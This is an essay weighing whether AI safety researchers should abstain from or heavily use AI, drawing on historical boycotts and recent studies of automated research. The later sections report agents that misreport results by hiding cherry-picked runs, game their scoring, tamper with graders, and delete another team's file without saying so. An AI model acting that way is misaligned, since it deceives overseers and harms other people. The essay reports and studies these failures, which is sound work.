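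SDI still found people to do the work. A spokesman told Nadis that the boycott had "absolutely no impact". James Ionson, who ran the university grants, said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. At Cornell, where the petition began, the engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money for his own research on semiconductor crystals, as Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, so even a complete boycott by universities would have left most of it running.

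The organisers had never relied mainly on depriving the programme of labour. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently. The petition was a message to Congress, and its record there is better. The table uses budget figures from Physics Today's *SDI* (1987).

| Fiscal year | Reagan's request | Money from Congress | Share of request |
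|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 65% |

SDI's budget more than doubled while thousands of scientists were signing the boycott pledge, but it fell increasingly short of Reagan's requests. Those requests were growing so fast that Congress might have granted a smaller share even without the boycott. Money was also tight, and the technology had serious problems. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, linked the programme's loss of support in Congress to expert studies that cast doubt on it. One congressional aide couldn't separate the boycott's effect from that of other criticism but told Nadis that "it all adds up". Even General Abrahamson, who ran SDI, contradicted his own spokesman by conceding that the signatures were "having a lot of impact".

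The pledge went further than many physicists would have gone. In a random sample of 549 APS members, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who was himself worried about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues.

Slayton's *Discursive Choices* studies the boycott as a social movement in which scientists had to speak both as experts and as political campaigners. They challenged how the military funded universities, but in terms that fitted the institutions they worked for. Historians haven't settled how much such campaigns changed policy. *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'* (2015) notes that historians have argued since at least the 1960s about how much influence scientists had over Cold War weapons.

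In 1957, 18 leading West German scientists declared that they would not work on atomic weapons. Nadis compares the pledge with their declaration and credits their protest with ending the government's programme. That is too much credit, because West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make such weapons, and the 1957 argument was mainly about whether its army should have access to American ones.

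### Amish rules for new machines

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, are the best-known refusers of modern technology, but they refuse it selectively. Each church district, usually a few dozen households, has its own rules, which members discuss and reaffirm twice a year. When a new device appears, a district may let a few people try it and see how it affects families and neighbours before deciding whether to allow it.

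Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had home telephones in the early 1900s, but their church banned them around 1910. Members worried that calls would replace visits and spread gossip. But people still needed to reach a doctor, and families later got permission to share a telephone in a small hut away from the house. Many districts made similar compromises about power. A farmer may run a diesel engine at the barn but plough with horses, and a furniture workshop may use compressed air to drive tools that normally run on mains electricity.

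The Amish give up a lot under their rules. Their farmers need more labour for the same harvest, and most children leave school at about 14, which rules out most professions. Members who want to travel far have to hire a driver. But the rules apply to everyone, so a farmer who keeps horses isn't competing within the district against a neighbour with a tractor. Amish small businesses have also done well despite the restrictions.

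The Amish have succeeded by their own standards, though they had no effect on the telephone or tractor industries and never wanted any. Their population has roughly doubled every 20 years, and the great majority of their children choose to join the church. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who studied them for decades, described their approach as a negotiation with modern life, conceding some points to protect what mattered most.

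The Amish example is a poor guide for people who fear AI, mainly because an Amish district can avoid most of what it dislikes about cars by not owning them, while a group that gave up AI would be just as exposed to a catastrophe as everyone else. Such a group could still use the Amish method of testing a tool's effects on the group before adopting it, and of allowing one use while forbidding another.

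### Programmers who wrote their own replacements

Free software means programs that anyone may run, study, change and share, whatever their price. The movement's founder, Richard Stallman, objected to proprietary programs because their owners kept the code secret or stopped people from passing on copies, which he thought gave companies unjust power over users. In 1983 he announced that he would write a complete free operating system called GNU. He left his job at MIT the following January so that the university couldn't claim to own the code.

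Stallman immediately faced the same problem as safety researchers. GNU was easiest to write on a computer running Unix, a proprietary system. He decided that using Unix was legitimate when it was crucial to building a free replacement that would help others stop using it. GNU's programmers then replaced Unix one component at a time.

After years of work, Stallman's group had most of the pieces of a free operating system by 1991, but no working kernel, the central program that controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, wrote a kernel that year. Combined with the group's software, it made a usable free system, which most people call Linux. Versions of Torvalds's kernel now run most web servers and, through Android, most smartphones. Stallman had also written a licence requiring anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to give others the same rights to it. Torvalds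 adopted this licence in 1992, so companies that improved the kernel and sold the result had to share their changes.

People who strictly refused proprietary software had to wait years for programs that its users already had, and some still avoid ordinary laptops because the wireless cards need proprietary code. There have never been many strict refusers. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman set up in 1985, has a few thousand paying members, while billions of people use software that the movement helped to create.

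Even committed programmers disagreed about how strictly to avoid proprietary tools. From 2002, Torvalds managed work on Linux with BitKeeper, a proprietary tool that its owner let the project use free of charge. Free software advocates complained. In 2005 the owner withdrew the offer, and Torvalds wrote a replacement, Git, which was working within days and is now the standard tool. The advocates had been right that the owner could take BitKeeper away, but Linux had benefited from using it for three years, and Torvalds replaced it quickly when he had to.

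In a 2008 book on the free software movement, the anthropologist Christopher Kelty argued that its members were unusual because they built and maintained the tools that let them exist as a group. Their software was more successful than their ethical aims. In 1998 some of them began promoting the same programs as "open source", stressing reliability and low cost instead of freedom. Companies liked that argument, and most people who use Linux today also use proprietary software without giving it much thought.

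### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five cases with AI abstention on four points that might explain why some refusals achieved more than others.

| Case | Did refusers need it for their cause? | Was there a substitute? | Individual or organised? | Did they hold something hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free produce | Slightly | Yes, but scarce and often expensive | Organised | No, unless very many joined |
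| Wiener and Rotblat | No | Other research | Individual | No |
| SDI pledge | No | Other grants | Organised | Yes, scientific prestige |
| Amish | No | Horses, shared telephones, air-powered tools | Organised and binding | No, and they made no demands |
| Free software | Yes, at first | Not until they wrote one | Organised | Yes, the skill to write it |
| AI abstention | Often, for technical research | Working unaided, or weaker models | Mostly individual | Money no, expertise sometimes |

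The SDI pledge and free software had the clearest effects on the outside world, and they are the two cases in which the refusers held something hard to replace. Organisation alone wasn't enough for the free produce movement, which had societies, shops and newspapers, because a planter who lost a few thousand customers could sell to the mills of Manchester. People who refused individually weren't always ignored, as Wiener's letter shows, but he had the advantage of being one of the world's leading mathematicians.

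However, these five hand-picked cases aren't a representative sample. Historians write about these refusals because they lasted, attracted famous people or led to something important. A group that gave up a useful tool, fell behind and dissolved within two years would leave few records. Critics expect the same to happen to AI abstainers, so the historical record underrepresents the outcome they predict. Similarly, in the free software case, for every programmer who refused a product and wrote a successful replacement, there may be hundreds who tried and gave up.

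There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the four points. Even if each point had only a yes or no answer, they could combine in 16 ways, and there are only five cases. The physicists had prestige, but they were also organised, had other sources of money and were attacking a programme with severe technical problems. Any of these could explain why Congress listened.

### Where AI abstention fits

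Mott could denounce slavery without wearing slave-grown cotton, and a physicist could criticise SDI without taking an SDI grant. Their refusals involved some sacrifice but barely affected their ability to campaign. A safety researcher who gives up AI loses some capacity to do research, perhaps a quarter of it for someone who divides the week between coding, writing and thinking. A campaigner who mostly organises protests or meets officials is closer to Mott's position.

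The physicists also kept their expertise. In the survey of APS members, opposition to SDI was strongest among those who said they knew most about it, and the physicists could keep studying lasers and radar with other funding. Expertise is harder to keep when abstaining from AI, so Rotblat's path may suit some people better. A researcher who uses the tools heavily for several years and then publicly stops would have first-hand knowledge and evidence of sincerity.

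The free software movement comes closest to AI safety in needing the technology it refused, and its founder, Richard Stallman, allowed an exception for using Unix to build a free replacement. A safety researcher could argue in the same way that using Claude is legitimate when it is crucial to making AI safe. But Stallman's exception ended once each free component worked, because nobody needed the Unix version anymore. Safety work has no obvious end point like this, since each new model needs testing and the best tool for testing it may be another new model. Abstainers also can't easily build their own substitute. A few programmers could write an operating system in their own time, but training a frontier model costs far more than a volunteer project could raise, so people who want a substitute depend mostly on companies that release open-weight models.

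Apart from QuitGPT's supporters, whose aims are different, most people who refuse AI do so individually. They therefore fall behind colleagues who keep using it, whereas a Princeton physicist who signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding was in the majority in the department. The signers did leave SDI's money to people like Shealy. AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of selection effect, but it mattered less in physics because nobody needed SDI funding to be an influential physicist.

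Safety researchers have little leverage as customers, but their labour and their willingness to vouch for a company's safety work may be much harder to replace. The nearest equivalent of the SDI pledge would be a public promise by leading researchers not to work on more powerful models or accept AI companies' money. They could make that promise and still use the tools, just as the physicists who refused SDI grants went on using computers, a technology the US Army had helped create.

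## What is the case for safety researchers using AI heavily?

The case is strongest for people who run experiments on AI models, since AI speeds up much of that work and they can't study the models without using them. It is weaker for theorists and people who campaign for new laws. Proponents favour strategic engagement, which means deliberately using AI tools, despite concern about them, to do more safety work.

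### Automating safety work early

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that safety researchers shouldn't wait for better models before automating their work. AI companies will automate the work of making AI more capable, and safety already gets too little attention compared with that work. People will also struggle to keep superhuman systems safe without AI's help. If so, safety researchers will eventually have to automate some of their work, and if they wait, they lose the progress they could make with the models they already have.

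Hobbhahn distinguished between automating a pipeline, where AI carries out steps that people have designed, and automating research, where AI also comes up with the ideas. In April 2025 Hobbhahn thought many pipelines were ready to automate, including those for writing tests for dangerous behaviour or attacking a model to find its weak points, but was much more doubtful about automating research.

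In one proposed pipeline, before a company finishes a new model, safety researchers write tests of whether it hides its abilities and whether they can trust it to monitor other systems. If the model passes, they immediately put it to work on making its successor safer. Hobbhahn expects nearly all this preparation to become obsolete once AI matches the best human researchers, but thinks even a few months' head start is worth having. Someone who refuses to use AI can't build such a pipeline or find out where it fails.

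Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Coefficient Giving, discussed a larger version of this plan in an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely more and more on AI to keep AI safe. Cotra admits that this sounds crazy, but compares it to the police getting cars when cars had also made drive-by shootings possible.

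Cotra worries most about how little time there may be. She thinks that by default only a year might pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control. She would rather it took ten or twenty. During that year, companies would have to move much of their AI labour from building better AI to alignment and to defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. If the plan fails, her best guess is that it will be because companies don't make this shift. A company whose AI did the work of 100,000 people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

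Anthropic has since made a small commitment of this kind. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future AI more capable. Safety researchers could use the model in the meantime. Over six generations of models, that would give them a total head start of 12 weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research.

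An outside researcher who starts using Claude gains practice but does not make Anthropic redirect its computing power. That practice will be useful later only if companies still sell their best models. Cotra expects competition to force them to do so at least when AI first begins to automate AI research, but she is unsure what happens after that. She advises safety organisations to have people watching for when AI becomes useful to them. She also worries that red tape will leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars.

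### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic has tested how much safety research AI can do by itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment is held back because it has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. People may face a similar problem when supervising systems smarter than themselves.

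Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on attempts by humans and by Claude to train a strong model using a weaker teacher. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model could get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% after a week. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

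A second experiment used problems closer to everyday safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattering the user, out of small models. They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. It also reduced the bad behaviour in larger models and on a test that Claude had never seen.

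The contest's rules favoured Claude. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas Claude could try about 150 methods and keep the best. On deception, Anthropic says, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which suggests that one person's untested proposal closed about 70%. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, Claude searches for promising methods and people refine them.

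### Problems that nobody can easily check

Both experiments used problems with a score that Claude could try to raise. Hobbhahn had warned against asking an AI to "do alignment research", partly because people might not be able to tell whether its plan was good. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post feared that automating experiments while neglecting theory would set off runaway self-improvement before anyone properly understood how to control it.

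Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develop this objection in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Their argument applies even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. It concerns tasks that have no clear measure of success and that humans systematically misjudge. People who train AI on their own judgements of such tasks will teach it to make errors they don't notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system.

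One such task is judging how strong several pieces of evidence are together. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If they share a flaw that makes them all err together, the chance is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more flaws than human researchers do, because many of them would be copies of the same model.

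This limits how much AI can speed up safety work. A safety problem might take people ten years, with half that time spent on work that is easy to check. If AI makes that half ten times as fast but can't help with the rest, the problem still takes five and a half years. Anthropic hopes to get round the limit by using the easier problems to learn how to train AI for the harder ones. It also suggests that trying a huge number of ideas could make up for AI's poor judgement of which are promising, though somebody would still have to recognise the good ones.

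The objection is a reason not to hand judgement over to AI, but it doesn't show that people with good judgement should avoid AI altogether. A researcher who lets an agent write the code for an experiment has more time to think about what the result means.

### Speeding up the most useful applications

A group can make the world safer without slowing AI down if it makes helpful uses of AI arrive before harmful ones. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is based on this idea, known as differential progress. They want people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to speed up three kinds of application. Some, such as forecasting tools, would help people see problems coming. Others would help rivals cooperate, for instance by checking that countries keep to a treaty. The rest, such as automated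 alignment research, would tackle particular dangers.

Speeding up a protective application by even a few months could matter if it then arrives before the danger it guards against. Suppose AI will be able to design a new pandemic virus 24 months from now, and software that stops laboratories from making one will be ready in 26 months. Finishing the software three months sooner would eliminate the two months without protection. A small team can attempt this without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying the dangerous ability might take a treaty.

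Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should already focus on building or preparing for such applications, which is different from having Claude draft a report. They estimated this figure by judgement, and suggest the share could reasonably pass half later. They recommend that everyone else get experience with the latest tools and try them slightly before they seem worthwhile, to learn which tasks AI can take over.

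One reader quit several projects in 2025 to try to get 30% of the field to do this work. Two months later, the reader reported that persuading people was hard and that they could wholeheartedly support few, if any, existing applications. The field seemed to lack people who could work out what to build.

Helpful applications can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that tools for cooperation could help a small group seize power. And a popular application, however good its purpose, brings revenue to the company whose model it runs on.

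Some of this advice also suits people who refuse AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to make some current work obsolete, so it may make sense to postpone that work until AI can do it cheaply. Cotra recommends starting now on work that AI won't speed up much, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty between the US and China. Someone who refuses AI could do either job with little disadvantage.

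### Knowing the systems at first hand

Some safety research is impossible without using AI. To find out whether Claude deceives people under pressure, researchers have to test Claude under pressure. One opponent of pausing AI says that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and mostly did theory, argued about philosophy or ran toy experiments.

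For other research, proponents say that regular use gives people a better feel for the subject. *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, tells newcomers that vibe-coding (letting AI write most of the code) will improve their intuitions about how models behave and which research is worth doing. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a similar point about the whole field. He thought the money researchers paid for ChatGPT was negligible, but he worried about the culture that refusal would create and asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who boycotted computers.

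One commenter answered that it was reasonable not to want to fund the company leading the AI race, and that this didn't make someone a Luddite. The commenter had friends in the climate movement who didn't fly, drive or eat meat, and rarely mentioned it unless asked. Ngo replied that making sacrifices to show one's virtue can become a habit that continues after it stops being useful. Neither had evidence about whether people who refuse AI understand it less well.

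Someone who uses AI only a little may misjudge what it can do. Webster, who helps staff at Coefficient Giving use AI, finds that people often try it first for writing, dislike the result and give up, although it is much better at gathering information and doing repetitive tasks. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly: Webster's guide for staff was largely obsolete by May 2026, a few months after Webster started the job. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use AI heavily for several years and then stop.

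Even so, knowing how AI behaves doesn't require using it all day. A policy analyst could spend a few hours testing each new model and do all their other work without AI. Everyday use also provides little evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it had a chance to escape control, which is the question that matters most to the safety field.

### Staying where the decisions are made

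*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that people worried about AI do harm by withdrawing from it. If they stop investing in AI start-ups, building apps or joining online groups for AI art, fewer people in those communities will take the risks seriously when the subject comes up.

The argument is stronger for AI research itself. Governments listen to leading researchers, who, according to the post, headed the list of signatures on a well-known 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about extinction. If 20 of them leave and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, the share who are worried falls from 30% to 10%.

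One commenter on the post agreed that these costs were real but wanted people to judge each case separately. The commenter said that someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep asking whether they are making that argument, what they are actually working on, and whether colleagues are changing their views. The commenter added that many people are confident the world would be better off if the big AI companies, especially OpenAI, had never existed. On that view, people worried about AI did little good by helping to found them.

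Most of this is about jobs and investment, and little of it applies to subscriptions. An employee can object in a meeting or refuse a task, but OpenAI doesn't know which of its hundreds of millions of users are worried about extinction. The table separates using AI tools from working for a company that makes them.

| | Using AI tools | Working for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Public models only | Stronger internal models and more computing power |
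| Differential progress | Can build helpful applications | Can also argue for giving safety more computing power |
| Knowledge | How released models behave | Also how the company trains them, though much of this is confidential |
| Presence | Little, except in groups where members use AI together | Direct contact with people who make decisions |
| Effect on AI progress | Brings AI forward by about a second a year on a $200-a-month plan | Depends on the job, and is greatest for people who make models more capable |

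The post also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who distinguishes sharply between these activities. Mowshowitz considers working on AI capabilities, or directly funding that work, about as bad as anything a person can do in AI, and building applications less bad, though it helps companies raise money. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. A researcher who accepts all this can turn down a job at Anthropic and still use Claude every day.

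Having a place in a group is a reason to use AI only if the group would otherwise exclude people who don't use it. A research group that shares its work through coding agents might exclude them. A university committee that sets rules for AI probably wouldn't, and might even want a member who abstains.

### How one funder uses AI

*How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes how staff at Coefficient Giving use AI. Webster's full-time job is to train them and set up tools. Webster also holds 30-minute meetings with individual colleagues, many of whom know they should connect AI to their files but keep putting it off. Staff have a channel for sharing what worked and what didn't.

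Some have built their own tools. One person on the farm animal welfare team wrote a plug-in that uses several agents to research a possible grant, drafts the write-up and helps prepare for the team leader's review. Another built a web app that turns a grant idea into a rough estimate of its cost-effectiveness, which a person then checks. A biosecurity researcher who runs teams of agents reports working five to ten times as fast, though people often overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Webster gives no example from AI safety.

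AI wrote such a bad draft of the article that Webster started again from scratch. Webster says AI can also make people feel productive when they have only produced more text or spent hours automating a job that takes a few minutes. Webster wants staff to keep writing for themselves because writing helps them think.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the funder already paid for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions, and that it should push grantees to test repeatedly whether AI could do their work. At the time, more than 80% of its grant money went on salaries. She said most of it might go on AI within a few years, possibly including billions of dollars in a short period.

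Spending on that scale would strengthen the companies far more than any individual's subscription does. By the method used earlier for a single subscription, paying AI companies $1 billion would bring AI forward by about five days. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's first experiment cost, the same money would buy about 45 million hours of automated research, or 23,000 working years. That looks well worth it if the research is useful. If most of the money goes to problems that are easy to check but don't matter much, the companies may gain more than the safety field.

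Time lost in this way may also be hard to make up. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined that alignment needs 1,000 years of human work, of which 900 can be shared among many people. The other 100 are four separate problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to solve those problems, even if the field gets all 900 years of shared work done in return. Five days wouldn't matter in that example, but repeated spending by many organisations could. The example also assumes that AI can't shorten the 25-year problems. Cotra thinks AI could help with deep theoretical problems, but that a hundred AIs working in parallel would still have to wait for one insight before looking for the next.

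### Is the argument a rationalisation?

Many people who argue for using AI would have wanted to use it anyway. A LessWrong user who finds it hard to trust the safety field pointed out that many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and then conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Some used to work for AI companies and stand to make money from faster progress. Cotra suggested that a funder might buy shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, so that it could still afford AI labour if prices rose. That would make sense as insurance, but the funder would also profit from an AI boom.

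A job can change someone's opinions without their noticing. When Ngo criticised the boycott of ChatGPT, a commenter asked him to mention that he worked at OpenAI, and he did. The commenter recalled growing much fonder of advertising after joining Google, and gradually more cynical about it again after leaving.

The argument could also spread without anyone deceiving themselves. In reply to the distrustful user, another commenter said that the technology industry, which many safety researchers depend on for their living, selects against people who reject its approach. Suppose 100 safety researchers are evenly split over whether to use AI heavily. If funders and employers give posts to 40 of the 50 in favour and 10 of the 50 against, 80% of those with posts will be in favour. To a newcomer this would look like expert consensus, although nobody had changed their mind. Pushing grantees to automate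 their work could have this effect even if the funder never asked what they believed.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the charge of insincerity. He said he would be shocked if even half of the safety staff he knew at AI companies weren't strongly motivated by reducing existential risk, and that people who just wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it elsewhere. His job gives him a motive to believe this, but he also knows these people, and the distrustful user may not.

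Supporters of engagement also have a psychological explanation for refusal. The 2023 post on withdrawal suggested that people fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better, and feel less responsible for harm that comes from doing nothing. These explanations may all be partly true, but none of them shows whether AI helps a particular researcher do useful safety work. Still, because of the filter, agreement among people with safety jobs is weaker evidence than it looks. Funders could weaken the filter by judging applicants on the quality of their work, however they produce it, and by paying a few people who reject heavy AI use to look for mistakes in the case for it.

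## What can heavy AI use cost a safety researcher?

Heavy AI use can leave a safety researcher less skilled, less original, more likely to publish false results and more dependent on the companies they assess. Practice, checking and disclosure can reduce most of these problems, so the problems alone are a weak reason to give up AI. The case for having a few researchers work without it is stronger.

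### Learning less

Some of the best evidence that AI makes people learn less comes from Anthropic, which has no obvious commercial interest in that result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, and none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, got an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

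People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points out of 27. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the averages may understate the time saved.

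The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. Researchers also need it to notice when an agent has written a faulty experiment.

How people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

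| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
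| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were slightly faster. But the groups were tiny, and nobody was assigned a way of using AI, so the people who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people on something new to them, so it can't show whether an experienced researcher forgets how to program after a year of using agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in the experiment did, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask.

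Two other 2026 studies partly agree with theirs. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, novices built an application and then had to repair a fault the researchers planted in it. The application still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions kept inspecting the buttons and menus, although the fault was in the code that fetched the data.

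*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, between 2018 and 2025. Most users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of people who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those who moved further towards AI-style practice tended to do better in settings without AI. One explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The researchers inferred AI use from patterns of practice, so they can't show that AI caused any of these differences.

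*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data mostly record how people apply skills they already have, and show much less about whether newcomers are acquiring skills. It would therefore be going too far to say that AI is making whole professions less skilled.

Researchers may not notice the loss. In the survey of scientists who program, O'Brien and colleagues found that the number of lines of AI code people accepted at once best predicted how productive they felt. Scientists who tested and reviewed code less also tended to feel more productive.

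Practice without AI is a remedy that sacrifices much less output than abstention. A researcher with U = 1.33 forgoes a quarter of their possible output by abstaining entirely, but only 5% by working unaided one day a week. Sticking to that schedule may be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They were paid online workers in a hurry, but a researcher with a deadline may face similar pressure.

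### Publishing false results

AI agents can now do most of the engineering in a research project, but they are much worse at judging whether the research is any good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars.

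Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed down training. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones. In Fable 5's working, the repeats are described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report included only a passing mention of them, and Sol's report left them out. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points. A safety researcher who read only the reports could therefore have published an improvement that didn't exist.

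The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the human paper but still didn't match its results, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

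The agents needed no human help with the engineering, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times. Those systems never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

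Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

Models perform better on everyday research work, but still unevenly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

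These failures don't contradict Anthropic's successes with automated safety research, where Claude was trying to raise its score on a test that people had chosen. Even there, Anthropic admits that its agents gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. Mathematics is an easier case, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. METR (2026) quotes an account of an Anthropic employee, not a mathematician, who got Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis by telling it to "take a real stab". But METR warns that simple prompts like this can hide the human expertise that goes into choosing problems and verifying solutions. Safety researchers have to supply that expertise too, but they have no program that can certify the answer.

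### How often agents cheat

The choice of model greatly affects how much checking a researcher has to do. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

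The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column is a calculation that assumes a researcher's tasks resemble Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and that cheats occur independently.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
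|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

People who object to particular companies may end up using models that cheat more. In these tests, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. Someone who leaves GPT-6.2 Astra for Fable 5.2 on principle gets a model that cheated about five times as often. Switching to an open-weight model to avoid paying anyone may mean having to check its work much more carefully.

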